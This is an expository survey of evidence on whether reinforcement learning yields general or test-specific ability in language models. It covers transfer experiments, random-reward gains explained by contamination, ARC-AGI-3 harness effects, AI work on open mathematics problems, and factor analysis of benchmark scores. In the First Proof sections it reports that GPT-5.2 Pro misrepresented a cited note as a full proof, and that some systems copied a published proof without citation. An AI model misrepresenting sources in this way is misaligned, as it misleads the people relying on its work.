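In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the same mathematics training to two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its results in programming, but not on every task. A transfer ratio measured for one combination of model, training data and held-out tasks may therefore not hold for another.

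The researchers think reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model tries. They compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy the base model had not tried on that question. Some of these strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than new, since a strategy it uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 attempts about 44% of the time.

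Their mathematical model of this process shows how training can help with one task and hurt another. With a single training problem, it reduces to

new probability of a strategy ∝ old probability × (probability after training / probability before training)^c

The fraction is the factor by which training changed that strategy's probability on the training problem, and c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose training raises the probability of using algebra from 50% to 90% and lowers that of trying every possibility from 50% to 10%. On a new problem, the model originally chose algebra 40% of the time and trying every possibility 60%. If c is 1, the two weights become 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the model now chooses algebra 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.12) ≈ 86% of the time. This raises its chance of choosing the right strategy from 40% to 86% if only algebra works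 on the new problem, but lowers it from 60% to 14% if only trying every possibility works.

### Reasoning Gym

With real examinations it is hard to know what a model has seen before. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, avoid this problem with more than 100 programs that generate new puzzles and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of puzzle at a time and tested it on others. Changes are in percentage points:

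| Tested on | Score before | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | – | +29.1 | – | +21.8 |
| Algorithms | 13.5% | +7.2 | – | +2.9 | – |
| ARC | 6.5% | −2.3 | – | – | −2.2 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | +16.6 | +15.6 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6% | – | – | +13.3 | +13.1 |
| Games | 8.4% | +0.8 | – | −0.8 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8% | – | +22.3 | – | +6.0 |
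| Graphs | 19.8% | – | – | +9.1 | +2.7 |

The model improved in 13 of these 16 combinations, by up to 29 points, and leaked questions cannot explain the improvement. This is some of the best evidence for the general-ability account, at least for puzzles. But the improvement did not extend to Chollet's ARC puzzles or the games, and 13 other possible combinations are missing. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) sets out a fuller test design for AI agents, training them in one environment at a time and testing them in all the others.

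Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format. Correct formatting earned a reward of up to 0.2, compared with 1 for a correct answer, and Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the rapid early progress to it. A model that starts at 0.8% in geometry may be able to solve more problems than it can answer in the required format. The paper does not tabulate each model's gain on the puzzles it trained on, so readers cannot calculate a transfer ratio.

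Transfer to established tests was weaker. After training on algebra, arithmetic and geometry puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B gained 9.7 points on MATH, a benchmark of contest problems, while a Llama model of the same size gained 1.1. Both gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, well within the margin of error.

### The number and variety of environments

Amodei expects broader training to produce broader ability. To test this properly, researchers have to vary the number of environments while keeping the amount of training the same. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, did so with Qwen3-8B-Base. One version trained on 20,000 problems of a single kind, in which the model writes a program that matches some examples. Another trained on 5,000 problems of that kind and 5,000 of each of three others:

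- predicting a program's output
- finding an input that produces a given output
- finding an input that makes a program fail a test

Neither version trained on mathematics, but the one with more varied training did significantly better at it. It was slightly worse at programming with one attempt per problem, but better with ten. In a separate comparison, raising the number of real programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000 helped little, which suggests that variety matters more than quantity. The evidence is limited because all four environments involve short programs and mathematics is probably the closest subject to programming.

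*EnvFactory* (2026) reports a similar benefit for agents that use software tools. The researchers trained agents in 50, 75 and 85 environments, and performance on unseen tool-use tasks improved with each increase. They conclude that returns diminish, since the first increase helped more than the second. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would be smaller even if every environment helped equally. The unseen tasks were also of the same general kind as the training tasks.

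*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "scaling environments" to mean collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, or building new worlds with different rules. Only the last of these gives a model practice at adapting to unfamiliar rules, which is what the two accounts disagree about.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

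Gains after reinforcement learning do not always mean that the model learned the task. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which did not depend on whether an answer was right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, this raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics contest.

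Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment and traced the effect to contamination. They gave each model the first 60% of every MATH-500 problem to complete. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining words exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the whole question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model could complete any problems from a newer set.

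The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems by combining random numbers and operations. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve accuracy, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from the prompt format. Qwen's base models do much worse when questions use the official chat format, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only restored the accuracy the models already had without it.

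Random rewards should push a good answer down as often as up, so it is still puzzling that they can strengthen anything. Shao and colleagues' explanation involves clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 85% can rise to 100%. The limit holds back rare choices more than common ones, so training may reinforce the model's existing habits. Qwen, for example, often reasons in the style of computer code, which suits many mathematics problems.

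Researchers have not settled which explanation is right. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study finding that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that random rewards can also help models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that the experiments used different prompts, and that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompts. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems also differ from MATH-500 in ways other than being new, so random rewards might fail on them for reasons unrelated to leaked answers. The result on AIME 2025 is a fairer comparison, although those problems are harder.

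Contamination is probably only part of the explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem before the tokens greatly changed the outcome, which suggests that the instruction brought out behaviour the model had already learned. The paper proposes using random rewards to measure how much ability a model already has.

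*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found something similar without random rewards. Training on chat prompts, with rewards from a program that predicts people's preferences, improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. Rather than transferring skills from chat, the training may mostly be bringing out mathematical ability that the model already had. Transfer in the other direction was limited. Training with an automatic check stopped improving open-ended answers after a certain point, whatever the prompts. This weighs against Amodei's claim that skills carry over from tasks a program can check to those it cannot. The study did not cover long reasoning or agent tasks, so larger commercial systems may behave differently.

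### Reading the earlier results again

A transfer experiment needs a second copy of the model that receives the same training with random rewards. Its gains show how much improvement comes from the format, from old habits and from remembered answers:

net transfer ratio = (held-out gain − held-out gain with random rewards) / (trained gain − trained gain with random rewards)

In the example with gains of 20 and 4 points, suppose random rewards alone would have produced 12 points on the trained tasks and 3 on the held-out ones. The net gains are then 8 points and 1 point, and the ratio falls from 0.2 to about 0.13. If random rewards improved only the trained tasks, the ratio would instead rise to 4/8, or 0.5. The subtraction assumes that the two kinds of gain add up, which may not be true.

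Huan and colleagues had no such control, and both their study and the Qwen half of Cheng and colleagues' experiment used a Qwen base model. Some of the improvement in their results may therefore not come from learning mathematics. The same doubt applies to the 9.7 points that Qwen2.5-3B gained on MATH after the Reasoning Gym training, especially since Llama gained so little. Leaked answers cannot explain gains on the generated puzzles and the card game, but better formatting could. *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of games for training language models, suggests another useful control, which is to compare a model trained on games with others trained on mathematics and on code. If all three improve equally on a held-out task, the improvement is not specific to training on games.

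Format also mattered for T0, whose median accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when its developers removed the instructions from the prompts. An evaluator could keep such effects out of the transfer ratio by teaching every model the required format before the first measurement.

Hidden earlier exposure is harder to remove, because a task held out of fine-tuning may still have been in the pretraining text. T0's developers checked that text for leaked test data, but they suspect it also contains many implicit examples of tasks, such as web pages that list trivia questions with their answers. If a model has already been trained on examples of a held-out task, a little training on something else may be enough for it to do the held-out task well, and this will look like transfer.

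Other problems make transfer look smaller than it is. A model that already scores 95% on a held-out task can gain at most 5 points, however much it learns. One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of errors that training removes:

share of errors removed = gain / (100 − starting score)

When Stojanovski and colleagues trained their model on some puzzles in a category and tested it on others in the same category, its score rose from 89.7% to 96% in arithmetic and from 5% to 16.7% in algebra. Algebra gained more points (11.7 compared with 6.3), but training removed 61% of the errors in arithmetic and only 12% of those in algebra. If a test is far too hard, a model can improve considerably and still get almost everything wrong.

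### From small open models to frontier models

Most of the reinforcement learning experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion weights, which is probably much smaller than the leading commercial models. Larger models may behave differently. In the FLAN experiments, the effect on held-out tasks changed from harmful to helpful somewhere between 8 and 68 billion weights. If reinforcement learning follows the same pattern, experiments on small models will underestimate transfer in larger ones. But frontier models are also trained for far longer than the 200 steps that Cheng and colleagues used, and longer training could further narrow a model's range of strategies.

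Larger models can also be tested this way. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes training GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 tasks from one environment, then testing it on 150 held-out tasks from the same environment and on outside benchmarks. But GLM 4.6 may already have been trained on tasks like those in the outside benchmarks, so a gain there could come from the new training drawing out skills the model had already learned.

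A frontier developer could avoid this problem by leaving one kind of environment out of a training run and publishing the gains on both the trained and the held-out tasks. It would have to choose that kind before the run and also leave out similar tasks, as Wei and colleagues did with paraphrases. Competition discourages the experiment, because the developer would be releasing a model that hadn't been trained on something rivals might train theirs on. It could use a smaller version of the model instead, but the result may not hold for the full-sized one.

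## Testing on unfamiliar and unsolved problems

Outsiders cannot make a developer exclude a kind of task from training, but they can look for tasks that developers are unlikely to have prepared a model for. They can invent puzzles meant to be unlike anything in the training data, or use problems that nobody has solved or whose solutions nobody has published.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is the series of puzzle tests that grew out of Chollet's ARC puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the series and designs every version to be easy for people and hard for AI.

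In the first version, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as "fill every closed shape with blue", turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The second version keeps this format but makes the rules harder to find, mainly by combining several in one task.

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. According to the paper that introduces it, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to try actions, see what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early preview with six games. Each game had eight to ten levels, and every level introduced something new.

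ARC Prize keeps some tasks hidden so that developers cannot train on them directly. In the preview, it published three games for practice and used three private ones to rank entrants. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of unpublished tasks. To run a model, it has to send these tasks to the company's servers, so their secrecy depends partly on the company.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, reports that scores on the first version stayed below 20% until 2024. The best entry in that year's ARC Prize competition reached 55.5%, and the best entry in 2025 reached 24% on the second version. Both competitions limited how much computing entrants could use, so these are not the highest scores any system has achieved.

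Progress was much faster on the third version, ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the software around it.

### One model with two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It controls what the model sees and what it can retain from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that they fit in the model's working memory.

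| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning made almost no difference to scores with the adapter, but with the Standard harness scores ranged over 45 points, and Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. The adapter's best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

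OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company says it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, because the model had solved a long-standing mathematical problem and completed a Pokémon game. Its scores tripled when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

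Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only the lower figure came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake, and gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. If Sol's score also tripled with the two settings, the other fair comparison would be 99.9% against about 23%. Astra is far ahead in both comparisons, so the harness can't explain the whole rise.

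Anyone comparing models from different companies should use the Standard scores, but a low score may mean that a model takes poor notes, not that it cannot learn a new game.

### What the fast rise could mean

Astra did well on games that ARC Prize had not published and learned them efficiently, which is good evidence for the general-ability account. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that an AI system might need much more exploration than a person even when it succeeded. Astra also kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up during the game, which is hard to describe as recalling an answer.

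A model can work through hundreds of possible moves in its reasoning before it takes one, and only the move it takes counts as an action. This limits the comparison with people, who had no scratch pad.

On the test-fitting account, ARC-AGI-3 gave developers a new target. The public games show the format, and ARC Prize acknowledges that all the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a "tightly bounded scope and format". Those features make similar games easy to generate and check automatically, as Reasoning Gym does with other puzzles. If a developer trained a model on thousands of such games, the private games would be new to the model but of a kind it had practised.

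No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this, and ARC Prize's report on Astra does not discuss how the company trained the model. The foundation has responded to progress by changing the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the move to games the first major change of format since 2019 and predicts that it will require new abilities, including exploration, memory and working out a goal.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling the model "a meaningful step change" in solving novel environments. But ARC Prize declines to call it artificial general intelligence, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for this is lacking.

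The near-zero scores at launch are some evidence for the test-fitting account. Models that did well on the grid puzzles could do almost nothing in the games, so what they had learned did not carry over. The harness may partly explain the low scores, given what OpenAI found with Sol.

The most informative score on a new format is therefore the first one, from models finished before the format existed. Astra's score doesn't meet that condition, because the model came out about six months after ARC-AGI-3 and more than a year after the preview. ARC Prize could run the same version of Astra on its next format before releasing any examples. A high score would be strong evidence for general ability, while a sharp drop would suggest that much of Astra's skill was specific to games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

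### Research questions with unpublished answers

Mathematics offers questions that nobody designed as a test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built an early benchmark of advanced problems called FrontierMath. It has several hundred unpublished problems, and each answer is a number or an expression that a program can check. OpenAI funded the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, has access to 28 of the 48 hardest problems on which Epoch tested models, along with their solutions.

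*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presents ten questions from the research of eleven mathematicians, who had solved them but not published the answers. They released the questions with encrypted answers in February 2026, and revealed the answers about a week later. Each question required a proof, so only experts could grade the responses.

The mathematicians also tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The best responses were correct, or essentially correct, for two of the ten. Their comments on individual questions show how much a model can find even when the answer is unpublished:

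- One correct response used a faster method than the contributor's own. The contributor, Tammy Kolda, then searched for the main idea and found it in an existing paper, which the model had not cited.
- The other correct response was to a question closely related to a theorem that its contributor had published in 2024, although the model's proof differed from his.
- On a third question, GPT-5.2 Pro cited a short note on Martin Hairer's home page as if it contained a full proof. It contained only a rough sketch.

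Other people tried the questions too, but the Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some of their solutions were nearly impossible to check and that it was sometimes unclear how much mathematicians had helped the AI.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, in which the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. About 30 experts graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution received a passing grade, meaning it needed at most minor corrections. One system solved a problem about random processes in a new way that impressed the referees.

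The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Three of them solved a geometry problem by adapting the contributor's proof of a similar result. Some of these solutions followed his paper line by line, down to the labels on the diagrams, without citing it. The referees also found that solutions often explained routine steps in great detail but skipped over the hardest ones.

The figure of seven out of ten combines the results of four systems and does not estimate how often AI can answer a typical research question. The organisers first tried the problems on several models and kept only those that the models failed to solve. They dropped one candidate problem because a model found that it followed immediately from a known result. This screening makes the set harder than an ordinary sample, but it also removes many problems that a literature search would be enough to solve.

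### Open problems on a fixed budget

First Proof's contributors knew the answers to their questions, but the 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős problems, chose them from 652 for their difficulty and interest. He thinks a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a leading journal. To succeed, a model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

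Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five models on 68 conjectures. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no internet access, though it could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

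Two successes give a rate of 3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 10%. From these results alone, the difference between Astra and any one of the other models could easily be luck. Adamczewski and Bloom's further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, are more convincing:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
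| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

Problem 1 shows what such a success involves. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and its largest number is 8. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} has it too, with a largest number of only 7. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest number, N, must always satisfy

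N ≥ c × 2ⁿ

for some fixed c greater than zero. Before Astra, the best known sets had brought N down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that N can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if the set is large enough, so no such c exists.

Having to write proofs in Lean probably makes the scores too low as a measure of mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model resolved in an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, largely because it had to prove a deep result that the original could cite.

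People and other AI systems have continued to work on the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI's page on *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. This total is not comparable with Astra's two out of 68, because it includes solutions by anyone, regardless of cost. To avoid contamination, Epoch plans to exclude a solved problem when it tests a model whose training data extend beyond the date of the solution.

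### OpenAI's manuscripts and the state of checking

That release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unnamed and unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results came from one fixed procedure, but some of the most prominent did not, including one about the Riemann zeta function. OpenAI did not publish its prompts.

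Experts soon found mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others, according to a Retraction Watch account cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the papers to be right or fixable but thinks that some contain errors, possibly serious ones, Infobae reported in late November in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, and he is mainly worried about those that did not. Three withdrawals out of 722 papers do not give an error rate, because the number of withdrawals depends on how many papers experts have read closely.

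Lean checks that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is new or that the proof matches the accompanying paper. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen then showed that the Lean proof did not match the written one, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

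The same article describes three more claims that OpenAI made on 26 October. The company published its model's work on two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in computer science. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory in physics, while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders cannot yet use this claim as evidence because they cannot read the proof.

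### Attempts, failures and costs

Announced successes do not give a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. The published studies differ in all these respects:

| Test | How the problems were chosen | Result | Who or what checked it |
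|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, second batch | Contributors' own unpublished results, screened against several models | 7 of 10 solved by at least one of four systems | Expert referees |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Difficulty and interest | 2 of 68 solved by Astra, with one attempt each | Lean |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Unclear | 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems | Lean for about 42% of main results |
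| OpenConjecture | At random from recent papers | Solutions proposed for 125 of 200 | A second copy of the same model |

Dividing OpenAI's 372 families by its 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but the real success rate could be higher or lower. OpenAI left out results it considered minor, one family may answer several problems, and some of the proofs may be wrong. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself. Infobae reports that Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would let others see whether they differ in kind from the ones it solved.

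OpenConjecture shows why the choice of problems matters. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers and gave them to three GPT models in turn, passing on only those that remained unsolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A new copy of the same model reviewed these and accepted 84% of them.

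These 105 results are not all new discoveries, because some of the conjectures had already been settled in later papers. Many of the counterexamples were standard ones that a specialist would try first, and some exploited careless wording. One model refuted a conjecture about graphs using a graph with a single point and no connections, a case the conjecture was probably not meant to cover. Authors often state a conjecture without having tried very hard to prove it, so an "open" conjecture may be one that nobody has worked on for even a few hours. Bloom's selection avoids most of these weaknesses, which is probably the main reason the success rate on his problems was so much lower.

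The number of attempts matters as well. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in three attempts about 70% of the time. Reporting only that the model solved it makes the model look about twice as reliable as it is. Repeated attempts can also raise the combined score on a whole test. In an older result on FrontierMath's 48 hardest problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six in each of two runs but eight in total, because it didn't solve the same six each time.

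Costs can mislead in the same way. The cheapest successful attempts at Astra's five Erdős problems cost $1,586 in total, but all of Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. In August, OpenAI estimated that finding solutions to ten other open problems took about $2,000 worth of tokens (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). If that estimate covers only the successful attempts, it is comparable with the $1,586, not the $220,000.

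### Old methods and heavy training

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. But a problem can be listed as open even though someone has already solved it. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SoylentNews, Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which is useful but is a different skill from solving an open problem.

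An open problem may still be solved by a known method. For example, the key idea for Kolda's question in First Proof was already in a paper that she did not know. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known technique that everyone had overlooked, and that experts may need a long time to tell whether a proof contains a new idea. Mathematicians also recombine known methods, so a proof that does this can still be real research.

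Astra's repeated solutions give some evidence that it was not following one stored method. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among its six disproofs of problem 74, and three among its four proofs of problem 126. This could still fit Cunningham's lookup-table theory if each argument consists of steps that are common in the literature. To test that, experts would have to identify in advance problems they think need a new idea, then see whether models solve them less often than equally old problems that seem to need only known techniques.

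Success at open problems also does not show that the ability extends beyond mathematics. Computers can check proofs unusually easily, so mathematics suits reinforcement learning better than most kinds of work. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI linked its first hundred or so solutions to less than a month of training, but does not make clear what the training contained. If much of it was mathematics, the results show that heavy training in one field can produce new knowledge in that field. That would refute the idea that training on checkable tasks only teaches models to repeat answers, but their ability could still be narrow.

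Even with the better settings, GPT-5.6 Sol was much worse at learning a simple new game than one would expect from its mathematical results.

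## Comparing scores with each other and with real work

GPT-5.6 Sol's uneven results are an exception, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings that different benchmarks produce and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Either general ability or broad training could produce this agreement. Another way to judge the scores is to compare them with how well models do useful work, although work can also go badly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

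### Reducing many scores to a few factors

Psychologists developed factor analysis to study intelligence tests. It looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations between many scores. With a single factor, it assumes that

z_ij = λ_j × g_i + e_ij

where z_ij is model i's score on benchmark j, measured in standard deviations above or below the average model. The model's position on the factor is g_i. The loading, λ_j, measures how closely the benchmark follows the factor, and e_ij is the part of the score that the factor doesn't explain.

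If the equation holds, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Suppose the correlations are 0.72 between a mathematics test and a coding test, 0.63 between mathematics and law, and 0.56 between coding and law. The loading for mathematics is then

√(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9

and the same method gives 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for law. The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor explains, which here is 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. A model that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on the factor should be 1.2 above average in coding (0.8 × 1.5). If it is 2 above average, the other 0.8 might be due to luck or to extra training in coding.

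Random scores also produce small factors, so researchers usually keep only factors larger than those they find in random data. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this for 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks of one leaderboard. (A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once.) The largest factor accounted for as much variation as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks, or 79% of the total, while the largest factor in random data would rarely exceed 1.79. The second largest was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor.

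*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks. This is not fully independent evidence, because both analyses used scores from the company Artificial Analysis.

Other researchers have found more factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single factor. Zhu cites a third study that found eight, and notes that the number depends on both the data and the rule for deciding which factors to keep.

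### The general factor and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used a related method, principal component analysis, which combines benchmark scores into weighted sums, or components, that capture as much of the variation as possible. The largest component captured about half of the variation and gave similar positive weights to tests of science, mathematics and coding, as expected of a general factor.

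The next component gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst saw the weights and said they simply described Claude. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

This component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, and Epoch named it after seeing the result. Epoch also estimated many missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are. But the pattern fits what outsiders know of Anthropic's priorities. The company concentrated on software agents, and its models did not become equally good at advanced mathematics. Epoch treats this as weak evidence that work on one ability does not automatically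 improve the others.

### Two explanations for the same scores

Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

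A strong common factor appears in both worlds. Suppose nothing that a model learns for one benchmark helps with another, and developer i spreads a total effort of T_i evenly over m benchmarks. If each unit of effort adds b_j points to benchmark j, then

score_ij = starting score_j + b_j × T_i / m

This has the same form as the equation for a single factor, with the developer's total effort in place of the model's general ability. In the example below, every benchmark starts at 40% and each unit of effort adds one point.

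| Effort per benchmark | Mathematics | Coding | Law | New benchmark, contingent world | New benchmark, deep world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 units | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 30 units | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% | 70% |

The three established benchmarks correlate perfectly in both worlds, and factor analysis would find one factor that explains all the variation in their scores. We can tell the two worlds apart only with a benchmark that nobody has prepared for.

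Real factors also reflect the size and age of the models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the dominant factor on an older leaderboard was apparently a proxy for model size. Many companies no longer publish the size of their models, so Zhu used release dates instead, which explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting every benchmark for release date reduced the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this fall runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, which is too wide to tell how much of the factor is due to date. Adjusting for date does not separate the two explanations either, because newer models have usually had more training of every kind and may also have more general ability.

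Giving every model the same preparation made the common factor stronger, which is better evidence for general ability but still not conclusive.

### Predicting a benchmark that did not exist

To tell the two worlds apart, an evaluator could calculate the common factor from existing scores, then test how well it predicts scores on a benchmark built after the models are finished. A strong correlation would favour the deep world, and a weak one would favour the contingent world.

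Zhu ran a weaker version of this test. Four of the twelve benchmarks, including a set of professional tasks called GDPval, are meant to resemble paid work. Zhu left out each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead explained 81%, but this advantage disappeared under some other statistical methods.

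These figures show that a buyer can largely predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the others. The reason is unclear, because developers knew about all twelve benchmarks and could have trained for each. The eleven predictors also included the other work-like benchmarks. Release timing and scale alone explained 46%, so part of the 77% may reflect only that newer and larger models do better.

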